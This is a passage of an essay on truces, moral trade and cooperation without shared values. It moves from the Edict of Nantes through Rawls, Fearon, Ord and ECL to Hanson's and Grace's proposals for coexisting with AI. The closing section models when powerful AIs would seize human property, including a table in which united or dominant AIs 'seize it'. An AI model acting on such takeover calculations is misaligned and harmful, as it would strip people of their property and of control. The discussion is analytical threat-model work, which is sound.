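Louis gave his own explanation in the preamble to the new edict, which appears in English in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (1995). He said that Henry had always meant to reunite the churches, that foreign wars had delayed the plan, and that peace now allowed Louis to complete it. Without mentioning the soldiers, he added that most Protestants had already become Catholics and that the old edict therefore no longer had a purpose.

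Huguenot exiles also saw a long-term plan, but described it as a plot between the crown and the clergy. According to van der Linden, many modern historians agree with both accounts that the monarchy never intended toleration to be permanent. More recently, historians have objected that this view makes the revocation look inevitable, and have given more weight to local memories of the civil wars. Each community handed down stories of massacres that it blamed on the other, and by the 1660s people were demanding retribution for crimes committed before they were born.

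Other causes help explain the timing. The forced conversions seemed to be working, and in 1683 some Protestants in Languedoc had taken up arms. Louis also wanted to repair his relations with the pope, and a truce with Spain and the Holy Roman Empire in 1684 freed him to act at home.

These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different weaknesses in a truce. If the crown was only waiting for its chance, the truce failed because of what the crown had wanted from the start. If memories of the wars did much to undermine the truce, it also failed because nobody had settled the old grievances. Something similar happened in the public goods experiments, where groups that had already been feuding found it harder to reach an understanding later.

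### Rawls's objection

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two hostile states. A well-made treaty is an equilibrium, since neither state can gain by breaking it. But each state is still ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense and may do so when circumstances change. Rawls had rejected Braithwaite's division of the musicians' evenings because it rewarded threats. He objects to truces because they are also unstable.

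Rawls contrasts truces between religions with an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposing religious and moral doctrines support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. In his example, one person's religion teaches that faith must be free. Another person follows the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. A third thinks the political principles are good in themselves and doesn't derive them from any wider doctrine. These people disagree about the purpose of life, but none of them would stop supporting toleration if their own group became dominant.

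Rawls's test of whether an agreement is more than a truce is whether each side would still keep it after becoming dominant. The Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century would have failed this test, because both held that a ruler had a duty to defend the true religion and repress heresy.

An agreement survives a shift in power only if each side's reasons for keeping it still apply when that side could win. Sincere moral reasons do not always meet this condition. Rawls suspects that utilitarians might fail it, because they would have to consider whether repressing a minority would increase total welfare.

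### The truce as a calculation

Suppose that victory is worth 10 to either side and defeat 0, that fighting costs each side 2, and that peace is worth 5 to each. A side that has a chance p of winning expects 10p − 2 from war. It keeps the truce as long as

10p − 2 ≤ 5

and so as long as p is at most 0.7. If the sides are equally strong, war is worth 3 to each and both keep the peace. If one side's chance rises to 0.8, war is worth 6 to it, so it attacks.

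The truce holds whenever each side's chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the sides don't need to be equally strong. It can hold outside that range if war does more damage. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 5, even a side that was certain to win would get only 5 from war, no more than it gets from the truce, and would have no reason to break it.

Toleration in France lasted 56 years after the Huguenots lost their fortresses, partly because France was often at war abroad. Van der Linden notes that forcing the Huguenots to convert would have risked opening a second front at home. Rawls wrote that a modus vivendi depends on "happenstance and a balance of relative forces", and in this case happenstance seems to have mattered more.

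Now suppose that a side also values toleration for its own sake, which adds v to the value of peace. It keeps the truce as long as

10p − 2 ≤ 5 + v

and so as long as p is at most 0.7 + v/10. If v is 1, the limit rises to 0.8. If v is 3, it rises to 1, so no shift in power makes an attack worthwhile. A side that came to regard persecution as wrong might instead put a lower value on victory. At 7 instead of 10, the most it could expect from war is 5, which it already gets from peace.

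This comes close to Rawls's idea, but a large enough prize can still outweigh v. If victory were worth 20, a side with v at 3 would attack once its chance of winning exceeded 1/2. Rawls wanted basic rights to be "beyond the calculus of social interests", so that citizens would not weigh them against other gains. In the game, that would mean removing the option of attacking, not just making it less attractive.

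### Fearon's commitment problem

The calculation doesn't explain why the two sides would fight instead of agreeing on new terms. When one side's chance of winning is 0.8, war is worth 6 to that side and 0 to the other. New terms worth 7 and 3 would be better for both. War always wastes 4 units in this example, so there is always some division that both sides prefer to fighting.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states ever go to war if this is true. One of his answers is that they may be unable to commit to a bargain when power is shifting.

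For example, suppose the Huguenots have a 0.4 chance of winning now but expect it to fall to 0.1. War today is worth 2 to them and 4 to the Catholics. A lasting peace is worth 5 to each, so both would gladly sign one. But once the Huguenots are weaker, the Catholics can get 7 from war, and they have no reason to keep a promise to accept 5. The Huguenots would then get −1. Unless the years of peace before that are worth more than 3 to them, they do better by attacking now. This is still true if the Catholics would later offer new terms instead of fighting, because they would need to give the Huguenots only slightly more than −1.

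A shift in power may lead the weaker side to start a war that neither side wants, but only because the stronger side can't promise not to take advantage of the shift.

Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism is behind preventive wars, attacks by states that gain from striking first, and conflicts over anything that affects future bargaining power. The Huguenots' fortresses affected their bargaining power in this way. The Catholics resented the fortresses, and giving them up might have made the Huguenots look more loyal. But the Huguenots would also have lost their main means of holding the Catholics to any later agreement.

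Fearon was less convinced by another explanation, that some stakes are impossible to divide. The Edict of Nantes divided the stakes of a religious conflict by sharing out towns, courts and public offices, even though religion seems like the obvious example of something indivisible, since nobody can be partly saved.

Valuing toleration can solve the commitment problem only if the other side knows about it. Suppose the Catholics come to value toleration at 3. They would then keep the peace even with a 0.9 chance of victory, because peace would be worth 8 to them and war 7. Huguenots who didn't know this might still attack first. Dees similarly argues that trust remains guarded as long as either side thinks the other sees toleration as a truce.

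### How a truce can grow into a consensus

Rawls did not think that truces were useless. He thought they were how an overlapping consensus might begin, and described the change roughly as follows:

1. People accept liberal institutions reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war.
2. The institutions settle basic rights and reward compromise, and people notice that they work.
3. Each side sees the other keeping the rules and comes to trust it.
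4. People begin to support the rules for their own sake. If they later find a conflict with their religion, they may adjust the religion.

The last step is possible because most people have never worked out exactly what their faith implies about politics. They can become attached to a constitution first and reconcile it with their faith later. Rawls suggests that it is hard to keep believing that people are damned after cooperating with them on fair terms for a long time.

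Dees replies that the French truce led to nothing of the kind, even in its first twenty years. He also shows why better enforcement, which can solve a prisoner's dilemma, would not have been enough. The French Catholics and Huguenots preferred an uneasy truce to a peace in which both sides sincerely accepted toleration, because that peace would have meant giving up hope of winning. He thinks they needed something like a conversion, a change of values that argument alone could not produce.

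Rawls could answer that France was a poor test. The edict gave the two religions unequal rights and made the Huguenots' security depend on a temporary warrant, whereas his argument assumes institutions that permanently guarantee equal rights. Where Catholics and Protestants were about equal in number, they often shared public offices, intermarried and used the same cemeteries.

England is a better example for Rawls. The Toleration Act of 1689 protected only some Protestants, but toleration slowly spread until Parliament gave Catholics full political rights in 1829. Dees attributes much of this to luck. The monarchs mostly supported toleration, the tolerated groups differed less in doctrine, and they shared a fear of Catholic France. He doubts that elections or free markets can start the process. Many Huguenots went into commerce, for instance, and their Catholic neighbours resented their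 success.

England also had many sects. Voltaire wrote that two religions would cut each other's throats, but that England had thirty, which lived in peace. The truce calculation could explain this even if nobody valued toleration, because with thirty groups of similar size, none has close to a 0.7 chance of defeating all the others.

### Can self-interest survive a shift in power?

Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, accepts Rawls's definition of a modus vivendi but argues that a democratic modus vivendi can be stable when power shifts. She objects to the comparison with a treaty because states that sign a treaty have no government above them, whereas citizens of a democracy create one and take turns controlling it. A party that loses an election may accept the loss because it expects to do better in the long run under democracy than by fighting.

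A party in power can be tempted to overthrow the constitution, but it needs help to do so. Basu draws on models in which citizens defend one another's rights, including rights that don't benefit them, because each expects the others to do the same. If enough of a ruler's own supporters would oppose an attack on the opposition, the ruler's chance of success may stay below 0.7 even when the ruling party is much larger than the opposition.

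This is a strong reply to Rawls's claim that self-interest can't produce a lasting agreement, but it depends on expectations that people may stop holding. Basu acknowledges that democracy may collapse if an unexpected event makes it less valuable to enough citizens. Her argument would also have given the Huguenots little reassurance, because they had no prospect of governing France and little hope that Catholics would defend them.

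### Gray's defence of modus vivendi

The British philosopher John Gray thinks Rawls was wrong to treat a truce as second best. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he distinguishes two kinds of liberalism. A review from the Hoover Institution describes the first as the project of designing one ideal regime for everyone, which Gray associates with Locke and Rawls. The second, which Gray supports and traces to Hobbes, is the search for institutions that let different ways of life coexist peacefully. Gray defends it with value pluralism, the idea that there are many human goods and people can't always rank them on a single scale. If several ways of life are good, no single regime needs to win everyone's moral support, and different societies can make peace on different terms.

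Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, objects that not everybody wants peace. A member of a warrior class might prefer to dominate others, or even to die fighting. In the truce calculation, such a person might count fighting as a gain of 2 instead of a cost, and would then attack whenever the chance of victory exceeded 0.3. Two such groups could never keep a stable truce, because at least one would always have a chance of 0.5 or more. Gray's argument therefore works only if each side wants peace enough, though their reasons can differ.

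Gray's position may also be closer to Rawls's than it looks. Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, argues that value pluralism does little to weaken the case for liberalism, and that a tolerable truce in a modern society would be more liberal than Gray expects. Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, says that Gray misreads the overlapping consensus, which Rawls meant as an ideal to work towards and a standard for judging societies. If so, a society can live by a truce while still hoping to reach an overlapping consensus.

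### Gaus and Muldoon on shared rules

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus wanted more than a truce but thought people could achieve that without sharing Rawls's principles of justice. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he asks each person to compare possible moral rules by their own standards. A rule is acceptable if everyone ranks it above having no binding rule on the matter. Usually several rules are acceptable and people rank them differently, so they can't choose one by reasoning. Gaus thought a society could settle on one through habit and imitation, much as it settles on a convention. Everyone then has a moral reason to follow it, though their reasons differ.

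This is a bargaining problem with a moral minimum, which rules out arrangements that someone has no reason to accept. Where several arrangements remain, the stronger group may still have more influence over which one becomes established. The problem has no solution if the parties are too far apart. For example, a Catholic in 1600 who thought that heresy destroyed souls might have preferred no rule at all to one that protected heresy.

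In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016), Ryan Muldoon describes a social contract as terms that people bargain over, try out and revise. He puts less weight on agreement than on what people gain from their differences. People with different outlooks notice different problems and have different things to offer, so they can benefit from one another as trading partners do. This gives each side a reason to want the other around, which the French truce lacked. But the resentment of Huguenot merchants suggests that people don't always welcome such gains, especially when they think their rivals are gaining more.

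### Agreement on values or only on rules?

| Account | What the parties must agree on | Why each side complies |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | Terms of peace | It wants peace, for whatever reason |
| Basu | Democratic rules | It expects to do better in the long run |
| Muldoon | Terms that they can renegotiate | It gains from people who are different |
| Gaus | Moral rules | Its own moral standards support them |
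| Rawls | Principles of justice for political institutions | Its own doctrine supports them |

None of these accounts requires people to rank all outcomes by the same ethical standard. Rawls comes closest, because his citizens share a moral standard for judging their institutions. He also says that agreement on principles is worthless unless people agree on how to weigh evidence when they apply them. But he thought a society could maintain agreement on a complete moral or religious doctrine only by oppression, so on his view, insisting on such agreement threatens peace.

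The French case shows that people may need to change their values in order to cooperate, even if they don't need to share the same ones. Neither Catholics nor Huguenots had to adopt the other's religion, or even stop hoping that everyone would one day adopt their own. Dees thinks it would have been enough for them to value peaceful cooperation much more than religious victory and to accept persuasion as the only legitimate way to pursue that victory.

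## Trades between people who disagree about right and wrong

The Edict of Nantes mostly paused the fighting between Catholics and Huguenots. People who disagree about morality can sometimes do more for each other than stop fighting, because an act that is a small sacrifice for one of them may matter a great deal to the other. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines a moral trade as a trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

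### A vegetarian and a donor

Ord's main example is a pair of friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that help very poor people, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. He likes vegetarian food but usually eats meat because meat is a bit more convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and that Paul will stop eating meat.

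Suppose Victoria values Paul's giving up meat at 10 and loses 4 by donating, while Paul values her donation at 9 and loses 3 by giving up meat. In the table, Victoria's payoff comes first.

| | Paul keeps the deal | Paul breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria keeps the deal | 6, 6 | −4, 9 |
| Victoria breaks it | 10, −3 | 0, 0 |

If both keep their word, each gains 6 by their own standard, though neither has changed their mind about animals or poverty. The deal depends on their disagreement, because Paul would probably have stopped eating meat already if he had shared Victoria's view of animals.

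Victoria and Paul still have to agree on terms. Suppose costs and benefits rise in proportion to the donation. If Victoria gives t% of her income, she gains 10 − 4t and Paul gains 9t − 3, so both gain at any t between 1/3 and 2.5. Nash's rule gives about 1.4%, while two friends might settle on 1% because it is a round number. Ord leaves the choice to bargaining theory and notes that the way people negotiate could waste much of the possible gain.

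Sometimes no single option is better for both. Ord imagines two people who usually spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects but would get much more done together. Suppose working apart is worth 5 to each, while teaming up is worth 9 to the person whose project they choose and 4 to the other. Neither would agree to join the other's project, but tossing a coin to choose one is worth 6.5 on average to each. Instead of tossing a coin, the person who gets the help could redirect some charitable giving to a cause the helper prefers.

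### Trusting the other side

Victoria and Paul are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each finds out once a year whether the other has cheated, the formula for the construction firms applies. Victoria has reason to keep the deal if d is at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 0) = 0.4, and Paul if it is at least (9 − 6)/(9 − 0), or 1/3.

The main difficulty is detecting cheating. A customer can inspect a greengrocer's apples, but Victoria can't watch all of Paul's meals, although Paul can ask to see her receipts. Ord suggests that the parties could also put money in escrow, leaving it with a third party and forfeiting it if they break the deal. If cheats had only a one in ten chance of being caught, Victoria would need to deposit something worth more than 40 to her, to outweigh the 4 she could save by cheating, and Paul would need to deposit something worth more than 30 to him.

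In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped strangers in different states swap votes, even though ballots are secret and nobody could check that a partner had really switched. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely fought state could agree to vote for Al Gore in return for a Nader vote from a Gore supporter in a safe state. Both voters preferred Gore and Nader to George W. Bush. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader still got a vote towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. Thousands of people posted offers, and an appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal.

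A partner's ethics can matter even if the other party doesn't share them. Ord points out that someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise makes a reliable partner. Consequentialist theories judge acts by their results, and most of them imply that a party should cheat if nobody can enforce the deal and no reputation is at stake. It therefore helps Victoria if Paul has strict views about promises, even if they disagree about animals.

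She also has to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal. Ord calls this counterfactual trust. Ordinary buyers rarely need it, because they don't expect to get the goods for free. If there is a chance c that Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, her expected gain falls to 10(1 − c) − 4, which is negative once c is above 0.6. The people who ask for the least in return are the most suspect, because someone who would hardly miss meat might soon have given it up anyway. Paul may not know what he would have done, and no contract can establish it.

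Long deals help with honesty but weaken counterfactual trust, because it becomes harder to guess what either side would have done without the deal. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest in short deals between friends or people of known good character. But even friends can doubt whether a deal changed anything, because they might have done each other the favour anyway.

### Donations that cancel out

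Two people can trade even on an issue where they want opposite things. In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports the bill. Someone points out that their donations will cancel out. Both like Oxfam, a charity that works on poverty, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead.

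If each thinks the two campaigns are equally effective, their original donations cancel out in both people's view. If each thinks their own side is twice as effective, each values the original plans as much as a $500 donation to their own side. The deal is then better for both if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. The deal would still work if one of them had planned to give much more, because they could apply it only to the amount the other matched.

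The website Repledge tried to organise such deals before the 2012 US presidential election. Donors would pledge money to a party and name an alternative charity. The site would match Republican pledges with Democratic ones, send the matched money to the charities and give the rest to whichever party had more support. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of legal doubts. The Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on Repledge's request for advice. Ord suggests a similar site for causes other than elections, where donors could set their own exchange rate, such as matching each dollar for one side with 80 cents for the other.

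The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* raises a problem with using compromise charities. If Oxfam gets closer to the most it can usefully spend, other donors may move their money elsewhere, perhaps to causes that Rebecca or Christopher opposes.

Sites like Repledge would also be easy to abuse. Someone who always meant to give $1,000 to Oxfam could pledge it to gun rights and wait for a match with Christopher. Oxfam would then get $2,000. The gun control campaign would lose Christopher's $1,000, but the gun rights campaign would lose nothing, because it was never going to receive the other donation.

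Other people might actually adopt the bad behaviour. Ord gives the example of someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat and starts eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. This gives him a threat advantage, because it makes the outcome without a deal worse for the vegetarian. If each of Victoria's deals led, on average, more than 0.6 other people to start eating meat for this reason, she would do more harm than good by her own standard.

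Ord replies that people would stop making offers they strongly believed made things worse. This seems right for harm they can see, but Victoria might never hear about the strangers who had changed their diets, even though she would notice that Paul had changed his.

### Where trade stops

Rebecca and Christopher can trade only because they both care about something other than guns. If they cared only about the bill, any outcome that was better for one would be worse for the other, as in the game between the hider and the seeker. Keeping their money would help them only if they wanted it for something else.

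Few people are that single-minded, but trade can fail even between people who are much less so. Suppose Rebecca thinks her side's gun rights campaign is ten times as effective as Christopher's campaign. She would then value the original plans as much as a $900 donation to gun rights, so she will refuse the deal unless she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does at least 45% as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

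People also can't make a trade over an act that one side won't permit, whatever it is offered in return. Philosophers use the term "side constraint" for a limit on what a person may do, however good the results. Ord accepts that people won't trade away their side constraints, and none of his examples requires them to. Suppose a slave owner offers to build a hospital if an abolitionist helps him catch a woman who has escaped. The abolitionist may think the hospital would save many lives and still refuse, however big the hospital, because she thinks the woman's freedom isn't something she and the owner can bargain over.

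An opponent of slavery might still pay an owner to free someone, if she saw this as a rescue and not as a recognition of the owner's rights. Parliament made a similar deal in 1833, when it abolished slavery in most of the British Empire and granted £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Someone who thought the owners deserved punishment could support the payment as the quickest way to end slavery. But the enslaved people, who had the strongest claim, had no say in the terms agreed between Parliament and the owners.

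If neither side can accept any trade, conditional strategies can support a truce at most. An abolitionist who thinks a truce would also be wrong has to persuade, outvote or fight the slave owners.

### Moral claims as preferences

One objection to the conditional view is that it turns a claim about what is right into one more preference. In the table of payoffs for Victoria and Paul, her belief that eating meat is wrong appears as a 10, and his liking for convenience as a 3. Ord notes that economists treat moral and self-interested preferences alike when they define trade. But Victoria thinks Paul ought to stop eating meat whether or not she pays him, and she doesn't see this as just a taste for less suffering. Slavery is the hardest test for this objection.

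Ord answers that a theory of trade works the same way whether moral views are more like beliefs or more like desires. People trade shares because they disagree about what the shares will be worth, and this works just as well as trade based on different tastes. He is right that the 10 can stand for either a belief or a desire. But the share price eventually shows which trader was mistaken, and nothing comparable will settle the dispute about animals. Argument can also change beliefs. If Paul could persuade Victoria that animals don't suffer, or she could persuade him that their suffering matters, they wouldn't need to trade.

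A better reply is that the table shows what Victoria and Paul can do about their dispute, not who is right. Victoria can take the deal and keep arguing with Paul. Similarly, a family can pay a ransom without conceding that the kidnappers deserve the money, and a theory of how ransoms work doesn't imply that they deserve it.

This reply works as long as nobody treats mutual gain as proof that a deal is right. Ord says that a moral trade is certain to be better only by the standards of the people who make it. If there is an objectively correct morality, the trade could make the world worse by that standard. He thinks this is unlikely because most people's moral views are probably near the truth. His reason is weaker in a society where most people with anything to trade approve of slavery.

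Trading may also change what people value. Ord uses Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing what is just, even if they first do it for other reasons. After a few years without meat, Paul might begin to care about animals. But he might instead come to see his diet as a service he sells, and go back to eating meat when the trade ends.

### Deals at other people's expense

Ord admits that a moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, but expects such trades to do outsiders more good than harm if people of all moral views take part. Cooperation between sellers gives less reason for optimism, because the shops that promised to match any competitor's price profited at their customers' expense, and pricing software can help sellers do the same without a public promise.

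Suppose two shops let programs set the price of an item that costs 2 to supply. There are 100 possible customers, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between 0 and 10, so at a price of p, 100 − 10p of them buy. Buyers all go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are the same. Prices must be whole numbers. A buyer's gain is the most she would have paid minus the price.

| Price at both shops | Customers who buy | Profit of each shop | Total gain to customers |
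|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 35 | 245 |
| 6 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

If the shops compete only once, a price of 3 is an equilibrium, because a shop that charges more sells nothing and a shop that charges 2 makes no profit. At 6, each shop is tempted to charge 5, which would attract 50 customers and earn it 150. Now let each program charge 6 until the other undercuts it, and 3 for ever after. Both programs do best to keep the price at 6 as long as d is at least

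(150 − 80)/(150 − 35) ≈ 0.61.

Programs that check each other's prices every hour would easily meet this condition, because a profit is worth almost the same an hour later.

The higher price earns the shops 90 more between them and costs the customers 165. The shops cooperate successfully without needing to share values or even communicate. The customers have no move in the game, so they depend on lawmakers who take their losses into account, but competition law usually targets agreements between sellers, which these programs never make.

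### Animals and other powerless outsiders

Animals have neither votes nor money, and how much conditional cooperation can help them depends on what people think the purpose of morality should be. People may want it for coordination, so that agents with different goals can trust one another and combine their efforts, or for doing good, including to those who can never return the favour.

How bad a wrong seems can depend on whether we judge it by the suffering it causes or by the damage it does to coordination. Factory farming seems to cause far more suffering than a few exaggerated research results. But the exaggerations may do more damage to coordination, because scientists who can't trust one another's results can't build on them.

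Self-interest gives people much better reasons to coordinate than to do good. Members of a group who keep robbing each other have an obvious reason to stop, and they may later find that they gain more by trading with their neighbours than by raiding them. But a powerful empire has little to gain from sparing people who can neither resist it nor offer it anything. If it frees its slaves, some of its citizens have probably come to think slavery is wrong.

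Some people act on their moral views even against their own interests. John Laurens campaigned against slavery in South Carolina although his father was a slave trader and planter, so abolition would probably have cost his family a great deal of money. Support for abolition is not always such clear evidence, because free workers may produce more, and one part of an elite may attack slavery to weaken another.

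Some consequentialists think the distinction is unnecessary because trust is a means to better results, so anyone who looks far enough ahead will see the value of keeping promises. But other people may not trust someone who keeps a promise only after calculating that doing so will bring better results. To earn their trust, she may need to care about keeping it for its own sake, much as Gauthier required of his conditional cooperators.

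It seems better for people to take their goals from their own ethics and let respect for a shared way of settling disputes limit how they pursue them. For example, a voter can think that the other party's policies are cruel, and work hard to defeat them, without drugging a neighbour to stop him from voting.

On this view, animals are protected only if someone makes their welfare a goal. *Coalition Dynamics as Morality*, an essay on the game theory of ethics, accepts a similar conclusion. In its ideal coalition, members count according to what they contribute. A member may care about equality or the happiness of others, and her partners should help her with that as far as she has earned it, or perhaps slightly further. A coalition also has to treat its members well enough to keep them from leaving, but this doesn't protect farm animals, because they can't leave.

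Farm animals would therefore be in the same position as Rosko, the dog in Cohen's example, whose protection depended on what his owner could offer. Conditional cooperation can help someone who already cares about animals do more for them, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to start caring about them.

### Cooperation without contact

One proposal would extend cooperation to agents who can never meet, trade or threaten each other. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose whether to cooperate, which adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. Defecting pays better whatever the others do. But if all 20 people reason in much the same way, a player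 who decides to cooperate has good evidence that the others will too. When Hofstadter tried a game of this kind on 20 of his friends, however, 14 defected.

Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe that is probably large enough to contain many civilisations that cannot reach one another. Some of their members may face the same choice between serving only their own values and also serving other agents' values when this requires little sacrifice. An agent whose decisions are correlated with theirs then has reason to act on a compromise between all their values, because doing so is evidence that they are doing it too. Supporters call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). An agent practising ECL may help others who can't help it back, but it considers only the values of agents who reason in this way.

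The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, in which an act can be worth choosing for what it indicates as well as for what it causes. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* defends such theories with puzzles in which considering only what an act causes seems to lead to bad choices. One reader replied that the puzzles are described too vaguely to count against the ordinary view that only an act's effects matter. Oesterheld admits that no experiment could decide the question. If a player cooperates with an exact copy and wins, a critic can always say that the copy would have cooperated anyway.

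It is also unclear what the compromise would contain. *A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics* proposes studying this compromise as the one optimal system of ethics. A commenter objected that each agent's decisions are correlated with those of a different set of agents, so each would reach a different compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published Oesterheld's paper, but according to CLR's *Overview* of the subject, ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

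The most serious doubt about ECL is over whose decisions are correlated. Nguyen and Aldred, in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, defend ECL with a model of a million agents, 10,000 of whom share the same values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or divide $3 equally among everyone's values. An agent that shares raises the probability that another will share by 0.002 if the two have the same values, and by 0.001 if they don't. With these numbers, sharing is worth about $30 to the agent's own values and taking about $21. If the second increase fell below about a third of the first, taking would be better.

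Oesterheld argues that agents with very different values can still reason alike, and that among enough agents even a faint correlation adds up. But adding more agents doesn't change the ratio between the two probabilities, which Nguyen and Aldred call highly contested. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks that agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values. Buhler suggests in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that this may be because the genes and experiences that lead two agents to decide alike probably also shape their values. If so, agents who never make contact can cooperate mainly with those who already share their values.

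## Two proposals for living with AI without agreeing on values

Agents that never make contact may have to share values to cooperate, but people and AI systems will share a world in which they can trade, sign contracts and punish one another. Many AI safety researchers still want to give AI human values, which they call alignment, before it becomes too powerful to control. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should look instead for AI that obeys the law, whatever its values. The AI researcher Joel Leibo and his co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want AI to follow the norms of whichever community it serves.

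### Hanson's preference for law

Hanson made his case in his 2009 essay "Prefer Law to Values", which Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists among Hanson's main essays on alignment. When Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would like to live among, most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid and easy to kill. About two dozen experts at a workshop were more willing to accept powerful robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

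Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where their skills paid well, good things were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check. They wouldn't look for a sickly population or consult a survey of its values. A retiree would care less about the demand for skills but would still want low prices and safe savings. Hanson thinks people will be like workers choosing a country while robots are about as capable as humans, and like retirees once robots are vastly more capable. People will then have little to sell, but if robots respect property, people's savings should buy them a comfortable life in a much richer world.

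In a later essay, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that humans might not survive an AI that was merely indifferent to them. Hanson argued that people already keep the peace with foreigners through trade, contracts and treaties. Each side needs to know what behaviour to expect and be able to translate the other's language, but they don't otherwise have to share values. Similar tastes can even make things worse. If everyone wants a view of the sea, the rich will outbid the poor, who would have a better chance of getting one if the rich preferred mountains.

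This is close to the pure conditional view, though Hanson doesn't claim that robots' values make no difference. He also notes that most of the horses that cars replaced could no longer earn enough to live on, but he argues that humans, unlike horses, can save now and rely on secure property rights later.

The comparison with retirement leaves out one reason countries protect retirees' savings, which is that younger citizens expect to grow old and benefit from the same laws. Robots don't expect to become human, so they would need some other reason to support such laws.

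### What shared values would add

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, agreed with Hanson that some kinds of shared values are useless. If two people each want pleasure for themselves, neither benefits from the similarity. But an AI could share a person's values in a stronger sense, by wanting that person to have what they want. Grace thought this would be far better than trading with an AI that wanted something else. People gain a great deal from trading with the world economy, but they would gain far more if everyone in it wanted above all to please them.

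She still expected laws to get more attention than values in practice, and thought they should, because laws are easier to check. Nobody can predict exactly how a more intelligent agent will pursue its goals, just as a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves. If people don't know what an AI with good values would do, they can't easily tell from its behaviour whether it has them. It's much easier to tell whether it has broken a simple rule.

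People already have this problem with companies. If they pay a company to make red paint cheaply, it may pollute water they care about. An inspector can usually find out whether the company gives its workers legally required toilet breaks, but not whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everyone's values. Most people also won't build the AI they deal with, so if they rely on its values, they have to trust whoever built it.

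One of Hanson's readers objected that engineers who can make a robot value obedience to the law could presumably give it other values too. This is a fair point about the engineers, but everyone else would still find the robot's obedience easier to check than its other values. Grace made an important exception for the case where the first powerful AI leaves nobody but its programmer with any influence. People can't enforce rules against such an AI, and its values matter most.

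### When the strong respect property

Grace had at first doubted that law could protect people from AI much more powerful than they were. An AI strong enough to steal someone's property would seem to have reason to whenever the property was worth more to the AI than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner could produce with it. Once machines could replace human workers cheaply, that might be true of almost everyone's property.

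She partly changed her mind because this reasoning describes one AI facing one person, when there may be many of each. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that a strong agent who robs a weak one faces the combined strength of everyone else. She gives two reasons why such a commitment might last that don't depend on human nature:

- Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without anybody reporting him. The people he approaches risk punishment even for keeping quiet.
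- A successful robbery makes the next one easier to organise, so those who take part have more reason to fear that they will be the next victims.

A rough calculation shows how strong the second reason could be. Suppose humans own 1% as much as all AIs combined, and AIs holding just over half of the AI wealth seize the humans' property and divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each becomes about 2% richer. If the robbery raises each one's chance of later losing everything by more than about two percentage points, the gain isn't worth the risk. If humans owned a tenth as much, an increase of 0.2 points would be enough to deter the AIs. Being relatively poor would therefore give humans some protection, as long as the AIs believed that one robbery would lead to others.

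Compassion also discourages people from robbing minorities, and AI may not have any. Grace suggested looking at how societies treat people who get little sympathy, such as criminals and members of hated minorities. She thought the law usually improves their treatment, but admitted she hadn't studied this closely.

Her argument implies that the strong will respect the property of the weak as long as

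value of the property to the strong < cost of seizing it + trade they would lose + legal order they would lose.

Some invented numbers show how the balance might change.

| Situation | Value of property | Cost of seizing it | Lost trade | Lost legal order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs about as capable as humans | 50 | 40 | 60 | 100 | Respect it |
| AIs far more capable, none dominant | 80 | 5 | 5 | 100 | Respect it |
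| AIs far more capable and united against humans | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Seize it |
| One AI stronger than all others combined | 80 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Seize it |

As the gap in power between humans and AIs grows, human property becomes easier to seize, and the AIs lose less trade by seizing it because humans have less to offer. The property may also become more valuable to them, because more capable AIs can do more with the same land and energy. The value of the legal order, however, depends mainly on how evenly power is divided among the AIs, so it can stay high even when humans are very weak. But three AIs that together matched everyone else's power could organise a robbery much more easily than millions of weaker ones, and an AI stronger than all the others combined could carry one out without help.

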